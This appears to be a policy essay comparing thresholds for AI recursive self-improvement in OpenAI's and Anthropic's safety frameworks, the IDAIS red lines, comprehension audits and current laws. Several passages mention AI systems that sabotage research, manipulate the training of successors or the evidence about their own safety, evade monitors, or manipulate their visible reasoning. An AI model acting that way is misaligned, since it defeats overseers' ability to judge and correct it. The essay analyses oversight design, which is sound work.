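Most of the numbers for the test are in companies' internal records. Cunningham and colleagues drew up a list of those that companies could feasibly share, and Burtsev's model adds the last three rows here:

| Quantity | What it is for | What outsiders know now |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute and capability of each model since 2024 | The growth of algorithmic efficiency | Estimates that range from 3-fold to 10-fold a year |
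| Research spending on staff, experiments and inference, with the growth of each | The growth of research effort, and so the return to research | Rough figures for staff and experiments, but almost nothing on inference |
| Research results of similar teams with an older and a newer model | The response of research to capability | Mainly surveys and counts of code |
| Share of the potential gains from AI's research that reach the next model | The closure, χ | No systematic reporting |
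| Time from an improvement to its use in further research | The limit on how fast gains can grow | Burtsev assumes six months |
| Improvements adopted from other companies | Amplification across a group of companies | No systematic reporting |

Total spending is not enough. If a company spends twice as much on chips and each chip costs half as much, it buys four times as many chips. So the company would also have to publish a price index for its research inputs. It could keep many sensitive details private by reporting growth rates and shares instead of amounts, but an outside evaluator would need the underlying records to check the reported figures.

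The comparison between models is the most valuable item, because how much research responds to capability is the least certain term. We could also estimate this term from the randomised comparison of teams that would measure AI's contribution to a speed-up, by dividing the gain by the gap between the two models' ECI scores.

The company would then have to repeat the calculation for every major model and publish each estimate with its range of uncertainty. Outsiders would get little warning from a single estimate of 0.56, but a rise from 0.4 to 0.56 to 0.8 over successive models would give them a reason to intervene before the loop could sustain itself.

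## Comparing the thresholds AI companies have written

OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a safety policy with a threshold for AI that automates or speeds up AI research. Neither company uses a reproduction number. The highest level in each policy has two conditions, one about what a model can do and one about how fast progress is, and meeting either is enough. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also has separate levels for acceleration and automation.

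### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, dated 15 April 2025, tracks three kinds of ability that could lead to severe harm: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI made self-improvement a separate category in this version because a rapid acceleration could be hard to track and the harm could be impossible to undo.

A model reaches the High level if its effect is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a "highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with what the researchers had in 2024. It is unclear whether the "research intern" that OpenAI announced in September 2026 qualifies. An intern is less skilled than a mid-career engineer, but a researcher can run twenty copies of OpenAI's system.

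The Critical level is for a model "capable of recursively self improving", which OpenAI equates with fully automated AI research and development. Either of two indicators is enough:

- The leading indicator is "a superhuman research-scientist agent".
- The lagging indicator is a model that causes a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeps this up for several months. OpenAI's example of a generation is the step from its model o1 to o3, which would have to take just four weeks. This implies that it originally took about 20.

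At the High level for self-improvement, OpenAI must meet a set standard of security controls. At the High level for cybersecurity, it must also have safeguards against a misaligned model (one that pursues goals its developer did not intend) before using the model widely inside the company. The guidelines for self-improvement do not list these safeguards, although the model would be working on its successors. At Critical, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Read literally, this means development could resume before the safeguards are in place, but OpenAI also requires safeguards during the development of any Critical model.

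OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders, recommends safeguards. The company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

This wording may soon change. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework. The company's statement that day, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), is mostly about cybersecurity. It discusses an attack by OpenAI's models on the AI company Hugging Face and evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. But it also mentions rapid progress in OpenAI's internal research, so the self-improvement levels could change too. Anyone applying these levels should first check that version 2 is still current.

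### How Anthropic's threshold moved

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is now in its ninth version, and Anthropic has reworded the threshold for AI research several times:

| Version | Threshold for AI research |
|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | AI that can significantly advance AI development |
| 2.1, March 2025 | Two levels: AI that can fully automate entry-level research work, and AI that can dramatically accelerate the scaling of models |
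| 3.0, February 2026 | AI that can "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year" |
| 3.1, April 2026 | The same doubling, defined as faster growth in AI capabilities and not as higher productivity of researchers |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Progress at twice the expected rate and twice the fastest sustained rate without significant help from AI |

Anthropic stopped using the entry-level threshold just as it was becoming hard to show that its models were below it. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but said that confidently ruling this out was becoming increasingly difficult and required more subjective assessments than it would like. Version 3.0, which dropped the threshold, followed two weeks later. The change did not let Anthropic avoid all the work that crossing would have required, though the timing looks suspicious.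 If a model had crossed, Anthropic would have had to make a written case that it had dealt with the main risks of misalignment. Since Opus 4.5, the company had already promised a report on the risk of sabotage for every clearly more capable model, whether or not it crossed the threshold.

The burden of proof also changed. From October 2024, Anthropic required an affirmative case that a model was far enough below each threshold, so doubt counted against the company. Under the present policy, Anthropic considers the threshold met "if we determine" that its conditions hold, so the threshold is not met if Anthropic can't decide either way.

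Anthropic called the April rewording a clarification that did not significantly change the policy, but the two readings set very different thresholds. Under the rule of thumb that progress grows as researchers' productivity to the power of 0.39, doubling productivity speeds up progress by a factor of only 1.3, and doubling the rate of progress takes about six times the productivity. In Anthropic's own example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency both triple in a baseline year, for a combined factor of 9. A year at double that rate has to contain two baseline years of progress, for a factor of 81.

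The July revision deals with a case in which AI helps a great deal but progress does not speed up. Suppose the company's fastest sustained pace without AI was 1, but good ideas have since become so scarce that it would now manage only 0.6 without AI. With AI, its pace is 1.2. That is twice what it would manage without AI, but only 1.2 times its earlier best, so Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed, because AI's help might continue only to offset the slowdown instead of producing an acceleration. This is sensible for a threshold meant to catch a runaway process, but it means that AI could take over most of the research without crossing the threshold, as long as progress stayed steady.

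Zvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* discusses the increasingly detailed definitions under the heading "The Rules Are Serious But Not Literal". Anthropic writes that the threshold, which should capture the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement, "has proven difficult to operationalize".

### What Anthropic's policy now requires

The present threshold covers AI that can fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams in important fields. For now, Anthropic tests only for AI research. Either of two findings is enough:

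- Anthropic's models could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers", at a cost within a factor of 5.
- AI capabilities are improving at double the baseline rate, and it is plausible that the automation of research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the doubling. The trend must also seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

The second route is in some ways easier to meet than it first appears, because AI's role only has to be plausible and Anthropic counts a doubling that it expects as well as one that it observes. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic relied on expected future models when it announced on 10 November that it had met the threshold. The last condition makes the route harder to meet. It comes closest to testing whether the loop will strengthen itself, but Anthropic gives no number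 for it.

Anthropic's policy does not call any of its levels an early warning. It says only that earlier or more easily measured thresholds, with milder responses, "may be sensible". Anthropic dropped the entry-level threshold, which could have served as an early warning.

A model that crosses the threshold counts as "highly capable". If Anthropic then publishes a risk report with significant redactions, at least one outside reviewer must see the full version and comment publicly. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, still decide whether development continues. They need approval from the board and from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, only if their case for continuing relies heavily on the risks that other developers would pose anyway.

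Anthropic also plans stronger safeguards for this level. They include keeping records of all critical development work, which AI would search for signs of trouble, and "moonshot" research into protecting models from the best-equipped attackers. These are goals whose dates can slip, and in May 2026 Anthropic moved its target for the first phase of the moonshot research from 15 May to 30 September to free resources for other security work.

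Crossing the threshold does not commit Anthropic to a pause. The company promises to delay development only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model, or if it has strong evidence that every competitor that will soon have one can show it has contained the risk of catastrophe, and Anthropic's own safeguards are weaker than theirs. Neither condition is met if even one competitor is close behind and cannot show that it has contained the risk. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases, but argues that if only careful developers stopped, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of development.

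*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, concludes that honesty about such limits is better than commitments a company would not keep. It also warns that the new reports still rely largely on what Anthropic says about itself, and that other companies might use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

### The two policies side by side

| Threshold | What the company measures | Baseline | Number | Who decides | What follows |
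|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | The model's effect on researchers' work | The same researchers in 2024 | One mid-career engineer's help per researcher | OpenAI's leadership, with internal advice | A High standard of security |
| OpenAI, Critical, by ability | Skill at research | Human research scientists | None beyond "superhuman" | OpenAI's leadership, with internal advice | A halt until OpenAI has specified Critical safeguards |
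| OpenAI, Critical, by speed | Time to produce a new generation | Equivalent progress in 2024 | One-fifth, for several months | OpenAI's leadership, with internal advice | A halt until OpenAI has specified Critical safeguards |
| Anthropic, by ability | Capacity to replace research staff | Anthropic's scientists and engineers | All of them, within a factor of 5 in cost | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Outside review of heavily redacted reports, and a delay in two situations |
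| Anthropic, by speed | Growth in overall AI capabilities | Expected and fastest sustained rates without significant AI help | 2 | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Outside review of heavily redacted reports, and a delay in two situations |

None of these thresholds depends on who wrote the training data, who set the objectives or how many people use the model. Leaving out data and public use is reasonable, since neither is a reliable sign of RSI. Leaving out who sets the objectives is a more serious gap, because a system could begin to rewrite the tests that select its successors without crossing any of the five thresholds, if progress did not speed up and people still did much of the research.

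Anthropic covers part of this gap with a separate threshold for misaligned AI, which applies to systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that could plausibly carry out sabotage. For the near future, Anthropic is mainly considering AI "extensively used within major AI companies", which might manipulate how developers train its successors or the evidence they use to judge its safety. Heavy use matters for this threshold because it gives a system more opportunities to do harm, whether or not the system improves itself. OpenAI's nearest equivalent is a research category called "Undermining Safeguards", for models that deceive people or sabotage the protections around them.

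### Whether OpenAI's Critical level comes too late

*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a critique posted online, objects that the Critical level takes effect too late, that OpenAI certifies its own compliance, and that nobody can measure the indicators.

The critique estimates that about three years of progress would accumulate before the lagging indicator took effect. It takes "several months" to mean six, and assumes that OpenAI's pace of progress jumps immediately to five times its 2024 level and stays there. Six months at that pace would produce two and a half years of progress, not three. In OpenAI's terms, that is six or seven steps as large as the one from o1 to o3. Six months of this progress would have happened at the old pace anyway.

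The figure depends on what "several" means. Three months would give only 15 months of progress. However, as the critique acknowledges, the estimate is too low because it assumes a sudden jump. If the pace rose steadily from one to five times the 2024 pace over a year, OpenAI would make three years of progress during the rise and another two and a half during the six-month wait. The objection therefore holds even though the figure is approximate. A company that levelled off at four times its 2024 pace would never meet the lagging indicator, although it would make four years of progress every year.

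The critique points out that Anthropic's threshold is a factor of 2. At double speed, a company makes a year of progress in six months, and Anthropic does not have to wait that long because it counts a doubling it expects. But OpenAI measures from its pace in 2024, while Anthropic measures from the fastest pace without AI's help. If OpenAI's pace in 2024 was already higher than its fastest pace without AI's help, a factor of 5 over 2024 would be more than 5 by Anthropic's method.

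The critique dismisses OpenAI's leading indicator because a model would meet it only after surpassing the best human researchers. That objection is right if "superhuman" means better at the whole job of research. If it means better at particular tasks, some models may already qualify. Claude can speed up training code far more than a skilled researcher could in a day, but the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested could not produce an acceptable paper. No one can tell whether the indicator is early or late until OpenAI names the tasks.

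A clause about competitors could also weaken the response. Fortune (2025) reported that version 2 allowed OpenAI to release a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing anything above "medium risk". The critique calls the clause an escape hatch, although using it would require OpenAI to acknowledge the change publicly, remain more protective than the rival and conclude that overall risk did not meaningfully increase. The clause is also poorly suited to self-improvement, because a rival's most important models may be the ones it has not released.

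Even so, OpenAI's policy is stricter than Anthropic's once a threshold is crossed, because OpenAI halts unless an exception applies, whereas Anthropic continues unless one of the two situations in its policy arises. The critique's comparison of 2 with 5 leaves out this difference.

### Whether anyone could measure it

OpenAI does not define a generation or explain how to tell whether two steps are equally large. It also does not say whether to date a model from when it finishes training, is announced or is released. These omissions conflict with OpenAI's own rules, which require the abilities in a tracked category to be measurable.

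The critique illustrates how uncertain such measurements are with Epoch AI's estimate of progress in pre-training algorithms, which has a 95% interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months, a roughly threefold range. The critique suggests that a fivefold acceleration might already be within the measurement error.

Suppose an assessor measures the pace of progress in two periods, with independent errors as large as the one in Epoch AI's estimate. A measured fivefold acceleration would have an interval from about 2.2 to 11, so the assessor could conclude that progress had sped up but could not tell a fivefold acceleration from a threefold one. A measured twofold acceleration would have an interval from about 0.9 to 4.5, which includes no acceleration. By this reasoning, Anthropic's twofold threshold is harder to test than OpenAI's fivefold one. In practice, a few months of data would give wider intervals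 than the years of data behind Epoch AI's estimate.

A better yardstick helps, since METR's estimate for Anthropic is precise enough to establish that there has been some acceleration, though not whether the factor has reached 2. OpenAI could therefore make its lagging indicator much easier to test by specifying an index, a way of dating models and a number of months. The leading indicator would need more work because there is no agreed test of research ability yet.

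### Who certifies a crossing

The critique notes that OpenAI's report on its safety tests of GPT-5.5, called a system card, lists no outside evaluator for self-improvement, although government institutes and private organisations tested the model's abilities in biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI would also bear the cost of halting development, so it has a strong incentive to find that a model falls short of the threshold.

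This can lead to disputes, as one from summer 2026 shows, though it was about cybersecurity. After the Hugging Face attack, several AI safety experts told Fortune (2026) in July that OpenAI's models appeared to have reached the Critical level. In August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a different model from the one involved in the attack. The experts judged a real incident from outside, while OpenAI relied on its own tests and on experts with access to the model. Nobody had the authority to settle the disagreement. OpenAI did at least treat being unable to rule out the level as a reason to act, which is a better default than waiting for proof.

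Anthropic has increased outside scrutiny of automated research. METR reviewed that part of the company's February risk report, then updated its review for a version with expected changes. An outside reviewer can therefore improve a company's reasoning. But METR did not decide whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold, and the policy gives no outside reviewer that power. Under the critique's proposal, an independent body would make that decision.

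### A two-month time horizon instead

The critique proposes replacing the Critical level with a fixed limit on ability. Development would halt when METR's 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, passes two months. The limit is two months because a good researcher might need that long to write a paper for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The critique calls the exact length arbitrary and suggests that even this limit may be too high.

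The idea has advantages because everyone would know the number in advance, an outsider could apply it, and no one would have to work out what caused a speed-up. According to the critique, the limit is about two years away if the horizon doubles every 3.5 months. METR counts a month of work as 167 hours, according to Infobae's *Inteligencia artificial* (2025), so the two-month limit is 334 hours. Claude Opus 4.5 has a horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Reaching 334 hours from there takes 6.1 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from the model's release in late 2025, the halt would come in the second half of 2027. Newer models have longer horizons, but they do not change this date if they are on the same trend.

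Such forecasts can change quickly. In early 2025, METR expected models to reach a one-month horizon between late 2028 and early 2031. At the faster rate, they would reach two months before then. A fixed limit still means the same thing when the trend changes, but there may be less time to prepare for it.

The larger problem is that current tests cannot measure a horizon of two months, or 334 hours. METR's estimate for Opus 4.5 had an upper bound of more than 20 hours, which METR attributed to limited test data, and 20 hours is only 6% of the proposed limit. To measure a horizon near the limit, METR would need tasks that take people less than two months and tasks that take more. If it used 20 tasks averaging two months and had two skilled people complete each, the timing alone would take 80 months of paid work. The industry could afford this, but the work would have to start well before models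 approached the limit.

A cautious regulator could halt development whenever a model's horizon was too long to measure. That would remove the gap, but the effective limit would then be the length of the longest reliable tests, which is far below two months. It would also give developers a reason to pay for better tests.

A 50% horizon is also a weak measure of reliability. Opus 4.5's horizon fell from nearly five hours to 27 minutes when the required success rate rose from 50% to 80%. At the same ratio, a model with a two-month horizon at 50% would have a horizon of about 31 hours at 80%. Frequent failures matter less in research if a program can pick out the successes, and more if each attempt uses expensive computing power. A long horizon doesn't establish recursive self-improvement, since a model could complete two-month projects in fields unrelated to building its successor.

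### The case for a late threshold

A late threshold makes most sense when the response is a complete halt. Stopping development stops safety work that depends on new models, and it may let a less careful company take the lead. If a halt over a modest acceleration proved unnecessary, executives and governments would be less willing to order the next one. A large acceleration is also easier to distinguish from noise, so fewer people could dispute it.

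Another defence of OpenAI's framework is that it includes an earlier warning, High, before Critical. OpenAI says that High should prompt major investment in safety research, operations and security, so that the company is ready before a model reaches Critical. A late halt is much less dangerous if this preparation happens on time. But the only safeguard guideline OpenAI lists for High self-improvement is a security standard. The case for waiting to halt would be considerably stronger if High also required outside tests, safeguards against misaligned models inside the company, and a finished specification of what would meet the Critical standard.

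Even with those additions, waiting several months to confirm the lagging indicator is hard to justify. If a new generation arrives every four weeks, a board that takes a month to decide will be judging a model that already has a successor. OpenAI could keep its factor of 5 but stop development provisionally at the first credible measurement, and resume if an outside evaluator found that the measurement was wrong or had a harmless cause. A false alarm would then delay development by a few weeks, whereas under the present wording OpenAI could make years' worth of progress before it had to stop.

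## Thresholds based on human approval and understanding

A company could stay below every limit on ability and speed while its staff lost track of what their models were changing. Some proposals therefore put the threshold at the point where people stop approving or understanding the changes, however fast progress is. The assessor then doesn't have to choose a baseline year or find the cause of a speed-up, but does have to decide what counts as approval and how much a person must understand.

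### The Beijing red line

The best-known proposal comes from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two pioneers of neural networks, were among the signatories of a statement after the Beijing meeting of 10–11 March 2024, according to Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’*. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) rules out any AI that is "able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". The rule also covers creating new systems of similar or greater ability, so a company could not avoid it by training a successor.

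The words "able to" mean that a company would cross the threshold if its agents could start a training run without permission, even if no agent had ever done so. An assessor could check this by listing which accounts can start training runs and trying to start one from an agent's account. The rule requires human assistance as well as approval, so on a strict reading, a manager's signature on a plan would not be enough if AI did everything else.

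The statement puts the burden of proof on developers. A later one, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, says they must show their national authorities that their systems will not cross such lines. The signatories also wanted governments to register large training runs, and countries to lose access to global markets if an international audit found their rules too weak. They called for methods of testing the red lines to be developed before there was a serious risk of crossing them, but did not define approval.

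### Understanding as a condition

A year later, Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) observed in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* that the criteria for meaningful approval were still unclear. Drawing on a two-day workshop with 20 participants, they call for understanding as well as approval. By the time AI agents automate most of a company's research and engineering, its staff should thoroughly understand the safety-critical details of how the company's systems are trained and tested. Staff should also be able to detect agents that misuse computing power, for example to train a model without authorisation.

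Under Clymer and colleagues' definition of "most", a company reaches this first threshold when giving up its AI agents would reduce its productivity more than laying off half its software engineers and researchers. Suppose output is proportional to the number of staff, and agents make each person *s* times as productive. Giving up the agents then reduces output by a share 1 − 1/*s*, while the layoffs reduce it by half, so the threshold is *s* = 2. Greenblatt's estimate of 1.6 for Anthropic's researchers implies a loss of 37.5%, which would put the company below the threshold. The fourfold gain the staff reported implies a loss of 75%, which would put it well above. The difficulty of measuring productivity therefore matters here too, but it only affects the date by which people must understand the work.

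The second threshold concerns AI agents that could reach catastrophic capabilities quickly, for instance within a year, using less than 100 times the computing power of a leading training run and help from only a handful of people with generic technical skills. By the time AI reaches this threshold, developers should be rapidly reporting new catastrophic risks to their home governments and have enough security to stop well-funded attackers, or the AI itself, from taking the software. But Clymer and colleagues call their thresholds "communication tools, not triggers for action", so a company without these measures in place would not be required to stop.

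### How a comprehension audit would work

Bodkin and colleagues propose an actual trigger. They build on work by Lin and colleagues, who in 2026 suggested that there is a "cognitive integrity threshold", a level of understanding below which human oversight becomes empty. Lin and colleagues would look for it by periodically checking what people understand without AI's help, and would have institutions take corrective action when they fall short. As Bodkin and colleagues point out, this doesn't settle how to run the checks at an AI company or what work a failure should halt. Their comprehension audit has four steps:

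1. Independent auditors working inside the company choose a contribution, such as an experiment or a change to the training recipe. It may consist of hundreds of code changes by agents. Whoever directed the work and accepted the results is accountable for all of it.
2. The auditors study the records without telling the team, then call a meeting at short notice.
3. The team explains the work in a session of perhaps ninety minutes, without using AI to produce the answers. For every important question about the design, the code's behaviour and the research process, at least one person needs a thorough understanding. Familiarity is enough for the results, and nobody has to explain the model's inner workings better than the field can.
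4. The auditors give a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. One critical gap is enough for a failure.

After a failure, the team must stop developing the contribution, and the company must pause every release that depends on it, including releases for internal use. The pause ends when the auditors verify that the team has fixed the problem. After repeated failures, the whole unit would lose its authority to release anything and would have to withdraw affected releases. No leading company has tried this yet, and Bodkin and colleagues suggest starting with a pilot that has no power to stop work.

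### OpenAI's line at full autonomy

OpenAI sets its threshold much later. Its chief global affairs officer set out the position on 9 September in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026). He wrote that fully autonomous RSI, in which AI would produce successive generations of more capable AI by itself, had not yet begun, and that "we should not pursue it unless and until it can be done safely". He also wanted governments to agree on safety requirements for when development should slow or stop.

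OpenAI repeated this on 21 September in *Building standards for the next phase of AI*. Mint's *AI could become ‘a danger to people’* quotes the company's warning that people could end up "unable to provide oversight on research processes they no longer understand". InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI proposed international standards, which would include common measures of progress towards RSI and rules on human oversight that trigger an immediate review. National governments would decide whether to adopt the standards, which would not require anyone to approve a model before release.

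Neither text specifies what an observer would see at the threshold or who would decide that crossing it was safe. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that OpenAI does not know how to achieve full RSI safely, so for now the position is effectively a promise not to attempt it.

OpenAI's use of the term has also shifted. In June, OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reported "early signs of recursive self-improvement" in current systems, meaning that AI was speeding up AI development. In September, Lehane described AI speeding up the same kind of research but wrote, "This is not recursive self-improvement". Each statement is true under its own definition, but a law that used the term without defining it would let a company choose either definition.

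OpenAI's 30 November proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, comes closer to a test. Chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman want limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Companies would have to show that they have adequate safeguards before their models pass each set level of capability. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the criteria for the first level would focus on whether people can monitor the models, and that OpenAI leaves enforcement open. This criterion could get harder to meet as models improve. *OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows signs of self-improvement* (Kumari, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thinks reading a model's reasoning is becoming less useful for monitoring because models are getting better at manipulating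 it.

The proposals differ most in who does the observing and whether anything has to stop:

| Proposal | What someone would observe | Who observes it | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing red line | Whether an AI could copy or improve itself without human approval and help | Developers, who must convince national authorities | Whatever national law provides |
| Clymer and colleagues | How much the company depends on agents, and whether staff understand the safety-critical details | Mainly the developer | Safeguards should be ready by then, but nothing halts automatically |
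| Cognitive integrity threshold | What people can explain without AI | Unspecified for AI companies | Corrective action by institutions |
| Comprehension audits | Whether the responsible people can explain a chosen piece of work | Independent auditors | A pause on that work and on releases that depend on it |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Whether AI drives successive generations by itself | Unspecified | OpenAI holds back until it can proceed safely |

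### When approval becomes a formality

Bodkin and colleagues analysed public code from 224 organisations with AI projects to see whether reviewers still examine what they approve. They put the bulk submitters in a separate group. In early 2024, at least one other person had reviewed about 80% of changes with no detectable AI use, and that share stayed the same. By June 2026, however, reviewers were writing only 46% as many comments per thousand lines on these changes as in early 2024. On changes made with AI, they wrote 36% as many as reviewers had in early 2024.

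Over the same period, the median regular contributor's output of code grew by 183%. Very roughly, reviewers wrote about as many comments as before, or slightly more, on nearly three times as much code. Longer but simpler code could explain part of the fall, and public projects may differ from AI companies. But the 80% group would have shown almost no change under a rule that required only a recorded approval.

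People who intend to review an AI system's work carefully can still approve it without understanding it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes how people make routine decisions with fast, automatic thinking and struggle to switch to careful analysis mid-task. It also argues that keeping a person in the loop helps only if that person can look into the work independently. Some researchers at OpenAI no longer examine the work themselves. Bodkin and colleagues quote one, Daniel Selsam, as saying, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Another said that staff have no choice but to ask a second copy of Astra to read what the first produced. If the second copy shares the first one's mistakes, the person who approves the work may never learn of them.

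### What one approval covers

The literal meaning of "improve itself" covers much routine training. Absolute Zero wrote its own programming tasks, trained on them and improved, but nobody approved the individual changes to its weights. Whether it broke the Beijing rule depends on how much a single approval can cover.

Requiring a person to approve every weight update would be impractical. At one minute each, 10,000 updates would take 167 hours to review, and a person could judge almost nothing from an individual update. If one approval can cover a whole run, ordinary training on self-generated data is allowed, because engineers start the run and design its checks. But a single approval could then also cover an agent that works for months and rewrites its own instructions during that time. The agents in Amazon's experiment rewrote their instructions between rounds.

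A better rule would require fresh approval whenever a person or system changes the reward, the test of success, the rule for selecting data or an agent's permissions. It would exempt routine training but cover the changes that let a system influence what its successors become. It would miss one case that Clymer and colleagues describe, in which a model keeps getting better at writing its own training data under a procedure that never changes. They call this case speculative, but it is a reason to also require fresh approval after a set amount of computing power has been used.

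### How well auditors could score understanding

Bodkin and colleagues calculate how many randomly chosen audits it would take to find at least one failure. A 99% chance requires 17 audits if teams would fail 25% of them, and 90 if teams would fail 5%. But finding one failure is weak evidence of how common failures are. With 17 audits, a company whose true failure rate is 5% would still have a 58% chance of at least one failure. Three months of audits can justify a closer look, but they can't reliably separate a careless company from a fairly careful one.

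The grades also depend on judgement, and Bodkin and colleagues admit that their rubrics are immature. To check the grades, two groups of auditors could separately grade the same recorded meeting. If they often disagreed about which gaps were critical, a single failure would be a weak basis for stopping a release. Auditors may hesitate to fail a company that can withdraw their access, so Bodkin and colleagues consider it a strong safeguard to make audits mandatory and have someone other than the company choose the auditors.

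A company can pass the audit fairly and still miss a fault that an agent has hidden in the code, even if its engineers can explain the design perfectly. Bodkin and colleagues mention a separate proposal by Chan and colleagues, called oversight red-teaming, in which a company directs an AI to sabotage research and checks whether its oversight systems detect the sabotage. Because this tests detection and the audit tests understanding, a company could fail either one and pass the other. A failed audit also isn't evidence of RSI, since people can lose track of a project that isn't making AI any better.

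### Whether to restrict weak recursion

Dean Ball objects to banning weak recursion, the use of AI as an input to better AI, because he thinks the ban would stop far more than the danger. In Hyperdimensional, he argues that the abilities people fear also have benefits. Better chemical design could produce new materials as well as poisons, and the software flaws an AI finds already existed and may already be known to a hostile state. AI companies also use AI to monitor their agents, strengthen their security and study how models work. Without this help, Ball thinks, making AI safe would be much harder and perhaps impossible. He compares the mood to that of a climate movement that, in his view, went from opposing carbon emissions to treating energy use itself as a sickness.

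This is a good argument against banning AI assistance, and against reading the Beijing rule literally and requiring approval for every change. It is weaker against comprehension audits, which allow any amount of AI assistance as long as people understand the result. The audits also support the practical human control that Ball favors, though they would slow some useful work. If agents finish 20 contributions a week and the staff can properly understand only five, the company has to hold back the other 15 or risk failing the audit, and some of those 15 may be safety research.

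The case for acting earlier is mainly that preparation takes time. Clymer and colleagues write that most safety practices take more than two years to prepare, and their second threshold concerns agents that could reach catastrophic capabilities within about a year. A company that began preparing only when it crossed that threshold could therefore be more than a year late. Waiting for strong recursion, in which AI plans and builds its own successor, could also leave fewer people able to respond. Bodkin and colleagues allow a team two months to regain its understanding of one important system after an expert leaves. Staff who had stopped following the whole research programme would need much longer.

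There may also be no clear moment to start. The Institute for Security and Technology's *IST Launches Initiative for Managing the Risks from Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) expects RSI to come through improvements that build on each other across models, tools and the software that connects agents, rather than through a single breakthrough.

These arguments conflict less than they seem to. Clymer and colleagues want preparation rather than a ban, and Ball supports outside evaluators, incident disclosure, strong security and audits while recursion is still weak. The remaining dispute is whether any work should have to stop before recursion becomes strong. Stopping a single contribution that nobody can explain is easier to defend than a general halt, because it affects little else and ends once someone understands the work.

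### What laws and bills cover

As of December 2026, no law in force appears to set a threshold for recursive self-improvement. The European Union's AI Act comes close in recital 110, which lists models that copy themselves or train other models among possible systemic risks, but recitals explain a law and impose no duties. Article 14 requires that people overseeing high-risk systems be able to understand what those systems can and cannot do. The article applies to uses such as recruitment, not to AI research, and Bodkin and colleagues note that it does not specify how much understanding is enough.

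California's frontier AI law, SB 53, covers some activity inside companies. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a compliance document for this law and the AI Act, covers some internal use of models where they might circumvent oversight. That would include an agent that evades its monitors while working on its successor, but not one whose work on its successor is approved by people who don't understand it. New York's RAISE Act does not take effect until January 2027. Two California bills that had passed the legislature by September, SB 813 and AB 1405, deal with independent assessors and AI auditors. As Lehane describes them, they could help create a supply of qualified auditors, but neither would require anyone to test what a company's staff understand.

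OpenAI's June blueprint proposes turning state laws such as SB 53 into national law and having the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body, measure RSI, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. CAISI's role would be "not to approve or block deployments", as quoted in Zvi's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*. The blueprint is not a bill, but Lehane wrote in September that several serious safety proposals were taking shape in Congress. Pachocki wants regulators to make companies publish their progress towards RSI, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*.

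Publishing the figures would help only if someone had decided how to respond to them. When the Institute for Security and Technology began an $875,000 project on RSI in August, it found no agreed signals for when self-improvement should lead to closer monitoring, coordinated action or a pause. OpenAI and Anthropic already publish figures on how much of their research AI does, but Bodkin and colleagues observe that neither has proposed a value that would trigger limits.

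## Judging a real case: Anthropic in 2026

Anthropic assessed its own progress in automating research several times in 2026. In February it considered the risk that this progress would lead to a catastrophe very low. On 10 November it told investors that it had met its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Its models had improved a great deal in between, but Anthropic had also reworded the threshold and changed the kind of evidence it relied on, so it was not answering quite the same question both times.

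### February and May: a correct conclusion with weak support

The February Risk Report was the first that Anthropic published under version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. In it, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and any weaker model posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. Part of the evidence came from a survey of staff who used Opus 4.6.

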